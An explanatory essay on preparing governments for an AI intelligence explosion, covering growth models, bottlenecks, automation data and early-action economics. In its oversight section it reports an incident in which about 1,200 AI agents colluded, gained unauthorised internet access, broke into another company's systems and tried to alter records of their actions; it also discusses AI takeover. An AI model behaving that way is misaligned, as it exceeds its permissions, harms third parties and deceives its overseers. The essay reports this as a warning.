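# Preparing for an Intelligence Explosion: What Governments Could Do Before Transformative AI Arrives

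## What is an intelligence explosion, and how likely is one?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research, so that advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. This was a topic for theorists for decades, but it now concerns governments because frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have begun handing parts of their research to those models. Laws, inspectorates and treaties can take years to set up, so a state that began work on them only once an explosion was under way would probably finish too late.

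Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion could lead to either, but neither strictly requires one. Thirty years of steady progress might produce transformative AI without an explosion. An explosion might also stop well short of superintelligence if it were confined to programming and mathematics.

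The fullest recent treatment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They concentrate on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. A developer can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Some economists define "intelligence explosion" more strictly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) defines it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is a property of equations more than a forecast about the world. The looser sense, years of progress happening in months, is the one that matters for policy.

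### The feedback loop

In the software loop, AI systems take over research tasks, which enlarges the effective research workforce. The larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce further.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large that workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough computing capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the daily work of 20 million researchers. They allow a factor of ten either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that frontier developers employ today. The calculation assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than current models.

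A better model then expands this workforce, either by needing less computing power, so that the same machines can run more copies, or by being more capable, so that each copy gets more done. This kind of feedback is not new, since people have long used computer chips to design better ones, but AI could do a larger share of the work of building its successor, in principle all of it.

The paper's supplementary material describes the loop with a law of motion from the economics of innovation:

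dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A stands for the quality of the software, E for the effective amount of research labour, and dA/dt for the speed at which the software improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, the workforce is the software, so E grows in proportion to A (E = kA). Substituting that and dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

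(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

If software quality doubles, the workforce doubles with it. This multiplies research output by 2^λ but makes the next doubling 2^β times harder. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, or r. If r is above 1, the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is exactly 1, the two cancel and doublings come at equal intervals. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

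If λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, r is about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and takes about 76% as long as the previous doubling. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software makes training cheaper. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, and the first nine take a total of 17 months. After that, a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

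The two exponents are averages of estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025) in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. They compared research effort with the growth of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval is roughly 1.1 to 3.2 for language models and extends below 1 for the other two fields, in one case to 0.38.

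The 17-month figure assumes that AI already does all the research at the start, that r stays constant, and that neither computing power nor data runs short. The calculation also treats a gain in training efficiency as an equal gain in the number of researchers, which Chan and colleagues themselves call potentially questionable. The historical estimates come from years when computing power grew very fast, so they may credit better software with some progress that came from more computing power. That would make the true r lower. Other omissions suggest a higher r. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a more capable researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

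### What could slow it down

Diminishing returns are the oldest objection. In many industries, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. But *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, if the work done per month grows faster than the difficulty. The parameter r measures whether it does, and the published-paper estimates mostly put it above 1. A second method gives lower estimates. Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI's own inputs between 2022 and 2025. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year while computing and staff, weighted by cost, grew at about the same pace, which puts r close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues also arrive at 1, dividing a yearly tripling of efficiency by a yearly tripling of research effort. These estimates place r at about the threshold for acceleration, before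 allowing for the other frictions.

Compute (computing power) is the more serious problem and the source of much of the disagreement about explosions. Researchers need machines to test their ideas, and a software-driven explosion would multiply the number of researchers but not the number of machines. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case where research output depends on both inputs and compute has two thirds of the weight. With compute held fixed, extra researchers count for only a third as much, and all their estimates of r drop below 1. The same cut would lower λ in the worked example from 1.40 to about 0.47. If the first doubling still took 4.5 months, the next would take 6.6 and the one after that 9.6. Five doublings would take about four and a half years, compared with 14 months in the original case.

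The size of that penalty is a guess, though. Chan and colleagues concede that if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. The constraint loosens if small experiments can predict what works at large scale, and researchers already make some such predictions from very small runs. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a milder version of the constraint, using a standard economic formula for inputs that can only partly replace each other. In that version, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. That limit is well above the tenfold speed-up in the worked example, so the bottleneck might take effect too late to prevent an explosion.

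The same disagreement appears in readings of Anthropic's own figures. Its technical staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Compute does not speed up along with researchers, so researchers would have to speed up by more than a factor of two for overall AI progress to double. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, guesses that the factor is about 3.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at around 5. Anthropic's estimate was roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about 40. These guesses differ by more than a factor of ten, even though they concern the present, where measurement should be easiest.

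Data limits vary by field. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace past 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. Models can get around these limits where a computer can check their answers quickly, as in mathematics and programming, because they can learn from their own successes and failures. This is true of most AI research but often not of biology, where an experiment can take weeks and give an ambiguous result. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, an acceleration in narrow, easily checked skills is more likely than a general one.

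Some research tasks may resist automation for a long time and limit overall progress, though nobody has good data on which tasks these will be. For example, suppose a training process has two stages that use equal amounts of compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one stage to almost nothing but cannot improve the other, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress is fast on the parts that AI can improve and then stalls on the rest. However, theoretical work by Davidson and others, cited by Chan and colleagues, shows that an explosion remains possible if automation spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research.

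That leaves the steps that take time, especially training runs, which can last three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies this friction by focusing on the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. In a toy model from 1985, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the modelled speed reaches infinity after four years. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in this way only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. If every loop takes at least some minimum time, growth cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large the improvement per loop.

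Real loops almost certainly have such a minimum. Ord therefore expects any explosion to pass through four phases: growth at the pace of human research, then a period in which the growth rate itself rises as machines shorten the loop, then steady but very fast growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau when growth reaches some limit. (His r is the exponent 1+λ−β, while Chan and colleagues use λ/β, but the dividing line is 1 for both.) The minimum weakens the case for runaway growth in the mathematical sense. Ord stresses that it is much less reassuring about safety, because a tenfold speed-up with no explosive curve would still produce a decade of progress each year.

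### Where automation stands

Anthropic has published the most specific figures on AI research automation, the share of AI development work done by AI systems. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a set of indicators, including an index that grades the company's research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, AI working with no human involved. At AL4, the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's research work at AL4 rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that more than 90% had reached at least AL3, at which AI does large portions of a task under close direction. None had reached AL5.

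These numbers need some care because Anthropic's own model judged how much of the company's work its models do. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude study how staff carry out each one, and had a separate Claude model assign the grades. The index also measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI had made its internal AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

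OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gives a similar account. It announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the humans' working time. People still direct the work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

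The evidence on whether AI can invent new methods, rather than just carry out well-defined tasks, is thin and mixed. Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper. The paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than a conference's main track. On one problem in AI safety research, AI systems working alone found better solutions than human experts had. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. This matters because a self-sustaining loop would need AI that can fix its own experiments as well as come up with them.

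Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 of a point. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive (1% divided by 0.065). One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. To estimate how much each point has raised productivity in practice, they spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. That comes to about 9% a point, below the 15% threshold.

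By this estimate, AI progress had not become self-sustaining. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return over that period was probably lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which the return was rising, and the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. Chan and colleagues take the same calculation as a sign that newer systems are probably nearing the threshold, which is plausible, though the data are too rough to show how near. Ord warns that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the trend may change later.

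### How soon, and how likely

A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, best given as a range of dates with probabilities. Simple extrapolation gives early dates. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and Chan and colleagues note that if this continues, AI will handle months-long research projects by mid-2028. The trend is based mainly on software tasks with clear measures of success, so it may overstate AI's abilities in messier work.

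Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and think the possibility of full automation in that time should be taken seriously. How much this would bring forward transformative AI depends on how far compute, data and slow human institutions limit the speedup. OpenAI and Anthropic say AI is already speeding up their research. People who expect that effect to compound will forecast earlier dates than those who expect these limits to absorb it.

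Few people have estimated how likely an intelligence explosion is, as opposed to when AI will be able to do AI research. The closest estimate comes from an August 2025 pilot study, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, which asked whether the growth rate of effective compute (hardware combined with software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong forecasting record, gave it 8%. Those figures now look dated, and a tripling is well short of a tenfold speed-up. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system might not work much faster than people, however.

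The evidence doesn't support a precise probability, but it does justify taking seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion within this decade. The main factors that have been measured are close to the threshold for an explosion, automation is rising quickly, and the strongest objection, that limited compute would prevent one, depends on a quantity nobody has measured well. Still, an explosion is far from certain, and a large but bounded acceleration seems at least as likely.

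### What the speed would do to government

Chan and colleagues describe three ways such speed would strain the state. They then call for more visibility into companies' research, ways to constrain it, and preparation for its effects.

The most direct problem an intelligence explosion would create is a shortage of time. Dangers from advanced AI that would otherwise arrive over a decade could arrive in a year or two, and AI would not speed up every defence equally. AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine within days, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture, ship and administer the vaccine. Cyber defence could do better, because much of both attack and defence happens at machine speed. Government is slow too. Anthropic observes, in a paper covered by The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that even an AI that could improve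 itself without limit could not hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates. Physical experiments and supply chains would also slow AI's effects on the world, which would give governments back some of the lost time.

Oversight would also weaken. People who no longer do the research lose the chance to notice problems and the skill to fix them, and the problem of using AI to supervise AI reliably is still unsolved. An incident from the summer of 2026 illustrates the risk. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to alter the records of their actions. In an automated research programme, systems that behaved like this could tamper with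 the training of their successors. A regulator that relied on the developer's staff for information would learn only what the staff understood.

An intelligence explosion could also weaken the checks that keep any one actor from dominating the rest. Courts, legislatures, companies and states restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. An explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, for example in cyber operations, and a rival state that foresaw this might be tempted to strike or threaten first. Within a country, a government that automates its functions needs the cooperation of fewer officials and soldiers, which removes one of the old obstacles to seizing power. The spread of AI capabilities to competitors counteracts these effects, but it takes time, and during an explosion years' worth of progress could happen in a delay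 of a few months.

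## Which problems can be left for advanced AI to solve, and which cannot?

If an intelligence explosion would leave governments short of time, they might work only on the problems that people must solve beforehand and leave the rest to AI. Many who expect superintelligence think the only such problem is alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. On their view, a misaligned superintelligence will take control, so nobody will be able to use the treaties and agencies that governments prepared, while an aligned one will design better treaties and agencies than any ministry could. Preparing for anything except misalignment therefore looks like wasted effort.

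Even useful early work may make little difference once AI can do the same work much faster. Suppose AI will soon speed up the search for new drugs a hundredfold. Work that takes today's chemists a year would then take less than four days. Spending more on the search now would help patients who need drugs before the AI arrives, but it would add almost nothing afterwards.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept the drug example but reject the general conclusion. The misalignment half of the argument is easier to answer. Misalignment is not certain, so the risk of it reduces the expected value of other preparations but does not eliminate it. If the chance of an AI takeover were 30%, a treaty that would be useful only without a takeover would keep 70% of its expected value. Most of their reply concerns the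 other half, which is harder to answer. Aligned superintelligence may arrive too late to help, or its owner may not want the problem solved.

### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together. Nobody could measure this, but the category is broader than existential risk. A technology that let a dictatorship permanently seize 1% of all resources would qualify, even though most of humanity's prospects would survive. Their list includes AI takeover, new weapons, seizures of power by people, damage to public reasoning, the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. It also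 includes opportunities that people could squander, such as the chance to share enormous new wealth.

To show why speed would make these challenges harder, they imagine the changes of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. In this timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and far riskier decision.

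If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. The danger comes from research speeding up while people and institutions do not. In an equivalent thought experiment, the century keeps its real length but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The comparison leaves out the AI advisers that leaders would have in a real intelligence explosion. The two sides disagree about whether good enough advisers would arrive in time.

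### Problems that arrive before the help

AI could cause a problem well before it could solve it. For example, AI systems that flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods might arrive before systems that could help govern them competently.

Seizures of power are the most serious case. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a company or a country. The superintelligence built later could be perfectly aligned with that group, and nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before a takeover by AI alone, because a takeover would be easier for AI systems with help from people who already had some power.

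AI's help also depends on what people do beforehand. In 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. If such restrictions remained, an aligned superintelligence could exist while the officials who most needed its advice could not lawfully use it. Governments can also collect specialist data so that developers can train AI in useful skills sooner. During an explosion, gaining those skills even a few months earlier could mean that a defence arrived before the threat. Slowing the explosion could help for the same reason.

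Nobody knows the order in which these capabilities will arrive, so confident claims about any single problem are weak. But preparing is justified if AI's help would come too late for even a few serious problems, because leaving everything to AI works only if help arrives in time for all of them.

### Chances that close early

Some problems may arise late but have solutions that are available only early, partly because early rules set precedents. The norms states are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how large their drone armies later become. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has lasted nearly sixty years effectively unchanged. A bad rule could last just as long, so early rules are safer if they expire or can be revised. This preserves option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

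Lead time is another reason some problems cannot be left for advanced AI. In 2020, a key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results were announced. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one cause may have been a rule requiring the US drug regulator to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. An AI that analysed the trial data in a second would not have shortened the notice period. Creating new institutions and treaties involves many such steps, some of which exist for good reasons, such as giving the public a chance to object.

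The same applies to choosing leaders. Political terms usually last years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer, so whoever is in charge when the intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when superintelligence arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want to help more responsible leaders into power beforehand. Governments would find this advice hard to use, since most already consider themselves responsible. It is more useful to AI researchers, who could refuse as a group to work for companies that cross certain lines. They would lose most of that influence once AI could do their jobs. The rapid rise in research automation at Anthropic suggests that their influence may already be shrinking.

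### Bargains before anyone has won

Some agreements are possible only while no one knows who will gain the advantage. The United States and China could promise that whichever of them reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might gain from making that promise today, but once one country had reached superintelligence, it would have no selfish reason to make it.

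MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources with a 20% chance of controlling everything. Both give 20% on average, so a country that cared only about the average would be indifferent between them. The guarantee is better only if the country is risk-averse, meaning that each additional unit of power is worth less to it than the one before.

To see how much this assumption matters, suppose a country values a share s at √s. The guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.20. Since √0.04 is also 0.20, the country would prefer any guaranteed share above 4% to the gamble. People are usually more cautious with money than this formula implies. The formula has a relative risk aversion of 0.5, whereas US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4.

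Those guidelines, however, are about money. Extra wealth becomes less useful as people run out of things to buy, but a government that wants to dominate its rivals might value the last bit of power as much as the first. The best reply in the paper is that superintelligence could create such abundance that even a modest share would exceed anything a country has now. That argument should be more persuasive to a government that wants prosperity than to one that wants supremacy.

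Overconfidence is another obstacle to a bargain. With the same square-root formula, a country that believes it has a 70% chance of winning will demand at least 49% of the total, because 0.7² is 0.49. Two rivals with that belief can still agree, since their demands add up to 98%. If each thinks its chance is 80%, each demands 64%, and no division can satisfy both. A bargain could therefore become impossible long before either country had won.

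The winner might also break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments are "very challenging", but they hope AI could help, for instance by building a treaty's limits into automated armies in a way that each side could check. But countries would need to make the bargain before the winner was clear, and the technology to enforce it might not exist until one side was pulling ahead. A promise to share after victory deserves little weight unless someone shows how to enforce it.

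Arrangements that spread power before the race ends are more credible. One proposal is to distribute data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. A leading state could abandon a promise in a day, but would need much longer to replace factories on an ally's territory. Bargains within a country also look stronger than bargains between rival countries. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, and Congress and the courts could turn that agreement into binding limits while they still have the power to enforce them.

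### Rules for digital minds

Digital minds are AI systems that might have experiences or interests that matter morally. Their treatment can't simply be left to superintelligence, even though the question is mainly philosophical. Nobody knows what makes a system conscious, and companies won't wait for an answer before building digital minds. They will have a commercial reason to make companions that act as though they have feelings, and to avoid awkward questions about other systems by training them to deny being sentient or to prefer servitude.

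Waiting to ask an advanced AI whether it is sentient may not settle the question. Its developer may have shaped what it says about its own status, so neither a claim nor a denial would be strong evidence. By then, companies might also depend on vast numbers of AI workers and resist protections for AI that would have cost them little to accept earlier.

The details are difficult because laws written for humans don't fit AI well. If every copy of an AI had a vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would gain the most political power. Someone could restart a digital mind from a saved copy after it had chosen to stop, so a right to leave might require a ban on reloading it. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss rights to own property, make contracts and sue, among other protections. They also propose design standards under which any sentient system could express its interests and refuse tasks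 for good reason.

They mainly recommend research into which rights for AI systems would be desirable and under what conditions, rather than granting as many rights as possible. Legal freedoms might give AI systems a peaceful alternative to seizing power, but they might also give misaligned systems the resources to seize it. This restraint seems right. A legislature has little basis today for choosing among these rights, and it might struggle to withdraw property from millions of AI systems after granting it. Research and basic design standards would be easier to correct, and they would give lawmakers something to work from if the issue became urgent.

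### Rules for space resources

If AI causes very fast industrial growth, space law could quickly become important. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and some materials that are scarce here are far more abundant on asteroids. A country or company that reached these resources first could turn a brief technological lead into a lasting material advantage without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and remains powerful largely because of that land.

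They suggest limits on claiming space resources, which could take effect only if an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. They also suggest requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System. Adopting these rules early would let people use superintelligence to work out the harder question of how to share other star systems before anyone claimed them.

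In March 2025, they expected major new agreements on space by around 2027, mostly on the basis of private correspondence with senior international civil servants. That now looks optimistic. The main opportunity was UNISPACE IV, a proposed United Nations conference. The *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* from UNOOSA, the UN's space office, suggested holding it in July 2027 and listed space resources among the topics. But Martinez's *COPUOS at a turning point* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the UN committee on outer space could not agree to hold the conference in 2027. The committee also failed to adopt its report, which left it without an agreed agenda for 2027.

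Martinez blames tension between the major space powers, a shortage of UN funds and the difficulty of reaching consensus among 110 member states. In one dispute, the United States rejected the term "developing countries" in documents, while China wanted to keep it. The transcript in United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026) shows that the chair proposed deciding on the conference by a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a deadline. The result would then go to the General Assembly. Even modest technical rules take a long time. In November 2026, an expert group was still drafting a recommendation that satellite operators provide round-the-clock contact points, according to WAM's *UAE reaffirms commitment to international cooperation, space sustainability at UN* (2026).

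A separate working group is drafting principles on space resources, which would be recommendations rather than a treaty. Its chair told the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* in April 2026 that the group was aiming for consensus by 2027. The group's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* found a general common understanding only on the basic concepts in its headings. The most important question is whether extracting resources breaks the Outer Space Treaty's ban on states appropriating celestial bodies. The clause on this question still had alternative wordings in square brackets when Space Renaissance International, an observer group, commented on it in *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

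Luxembourg, the United States, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil are among the countries developing their own laws on space resources, according to a UN official quoted in the Daily Tribune's *UN official tackles space law challenges at UP* (2026). Precedents are therefore forming early, as MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted, but through national laws, without the international agreement they hoped for. At the UN in June, some documents became available only on the last afternoon, which left non-English-speaking delegations little time to read the draft report. Better AI could remove some delays like this through faster translation, but that would not settle the disagreements between governments.

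### What can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse would postpone most work on nanotechnology that builds objects atom by atom and on technology for reshaping people's preferences. They expect both to come late in an intelligence explosion, so they see limited value in preparing now, beyond having a few people develop expertise. They also concede that someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the next century's challenges would have missed many of them. This counts against detailed early plans in general, because a government could spend years regulating a technology that never appears in the form it expected.

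Toby Ord had considered this trade-off more than a decade earlier in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Distant problems are hard to see clearly, which he calls "nearsightedness", and this favours waiting. Other considerations favour starting early. It is easier to set a field's course before it has momentum, and investments in skills or in recruiting more people bring benefits over many years. Some work also has what he calls serial depth, meaning that its steps must be done in order, so extra workers later cannot fully make up for a late start.

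Ord concluded that the next decade should include more work on setting direction, building skills and growing the effort. For a government, that would mean training officials and setting up adaptable institutions before writing detailed rules for technologies that don't yet exist. But he was writing about efforts that would last for decades, and his "next decade" ended in 2024. If transformative AI could arrive within a few years, governments can no longer put off direct work on the nearest dangers until the groundwork is finished.

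Serial depth also matters more in an intelligence explosion than it did in Ord's original setting. Millions of AI researchers could test drug candidates in parallel on computers, so starting that work late would do little harm. But a treaty's negotiation, ratification and first inspection have to happen in sequence, however many AI researchers are available.

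## When is it better to act early than to wait for more information?

A government that starts work on a treaty or an inspectorate years ahead has to design it while still knowing little about the danger. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, industries and daily habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car, which lawmakers could have reshaped cheaply in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution it would cause.

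Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite the Collingridge dilemma often neglect the remedies Collingridge proposed. He advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions with a low "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistake. He also warned against projects with long lead times and heavy capital costs, because a society discovers any mistake late and then pays a great deal to undo it. The same advice applies to laws, which can also be slow to pass and hard to repeal.

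The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control worked well when a technology caused harm in a familiar way, even if the technology itself was new. It also worked in aviation and nuclear power, where competent organisations ran a limited number of standardised systems and could build in several layers of protection. Control was harder for capabilities that were diffuse and poorly defined. AI's uses are diffuse, but only a few companies build the most capable models, so early control is more likely to work on development than on use.

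This dilemma is worse when a technology changes faster than the law can, which legal scholars call a "pacing problem." Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, add that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. For example, the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by about 25% a year.

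### What waiting is worth

Economists have a precise account of when delay pays. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a piece of land that its owner could either preserve or develop. Development is irreversible, whereas an owner who preserves the land now can still develop it later. Twenty years later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analysed business investments that a firm cannot undo. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that both analyses lead to the same formula for option value:

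option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

B₀ and B₁ are the future benefits of holding back and of going ahead, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the average result for someone who learns which choice is better before choosing. The second is the average result for someone who has to choose now, knowing only the average benefit of each choice. The first term is never smaller than the second, so option value is never negative.

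Suppose a factory costs 1,600 and makes one item a year for ever. The item sells for 200 today, and from next year the price will be either 300 or 100 for good, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings in 200 + 200/0.1 = 2,200 on average, a profit of 600. If the firm waits a year, it can see the new price and choose to build only if the price has risen. This gives it a 50% chance of making 3,300 − 1,600 = 1,700 next year, which is worth 773 today. Waiting is therefore worth 173 more than building now, even though building now is profitable.

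This result holds only if the firm learns something useful during the delay. Delay can also do irreversible damage. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate policy, where a government that puts off cutting emissions avoids costs it could never recover but allows warming it could never reverse. AI policy carries both risks, because a legislature may be unable to repeal a bad law and nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have copied it. Option value therefore supports whichever step is easier to undo, whether that is acting or waiting.

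### Lead time and warning time

Suppose a government is deciding when to start work on a safety measure that costs 1 and is worth 10 if it is ready when transformative AI arrives. There is a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives in two years and a 70% chance that it never does. The government will learn which after one year.

If the measure takes two years to build, starting now is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 on average. A government that waits can't finish in time, so it builds nothing and gets 0. If the measure takes one year to build, starting now is still worth 2, but waiting is worth 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 2.7, because the government builds the measure only if it turns out to need it.

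The choice depends on whether the lead time, from deciding on a measure to having it work, is longer than the warning time, from clear evidence of a danger to its arrival. The probability of transformative AI matters less than one might expect. If a measure takes two years to build, starting now is better than waiting whenever that probability is above 10%, but if it takes one year, waiting is better unless transformative AI is certain.

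A government loses 2 if it waits when it should have started, but only 0.7 if it starts when it could have waited. If it isn't sure it could finish the job in a year, waiting is better only if its chance of doing so is above about 77%. Doubts about the warning have a similar effect. Even if the measure is certain to take one year, waiting for clear evidence is better than starting now only if the chance of getting that evidence in time is above 74%.

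So far, the only cost of acting early is the money, but a mistaken rule can also do harm for as long as it stays in force. Making a rule easy to repeal can therefore matter as much as getting it right. Suppose a rule written now has a 20% chance of being wrong and doing harm worth 10, whether or not transformative AI arrives. The expected harm is 2, which cancels the gain from starting early. If the legislature could repeal the rule after it had done harm worth only 1, the expected harm would be 0.2 and starting early would still be worth 1.8.

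A government can often do better still by splitting a measure into stages. Suppose the first year of a two-year measure is spent drafting powers and training staff and costs 0.2, and the second year costs 0.8. Paying for the first year now, and for the second only if the warning comes, is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 2.56, compared with 2 for committing to everything at once. An if-then commitment, a rule agreed in advance that takes effect only when a stated condition is met, works similarly. Legislators do the slow work early and put off most of the cost until they know they need the rule.

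### Slowing a technology in order to learn

In the example, the government doesn't affect when AI arrives. A government might instead regulate early to slow the technology down while people find out how dangerous it is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some sectors can't switch back to the old one.

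Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is mildly reassuring. If μ is the believed probability of a disaster and λ is the rate at which it would strike if it were coming, then

dμ/dt = −λμ(1−μ)

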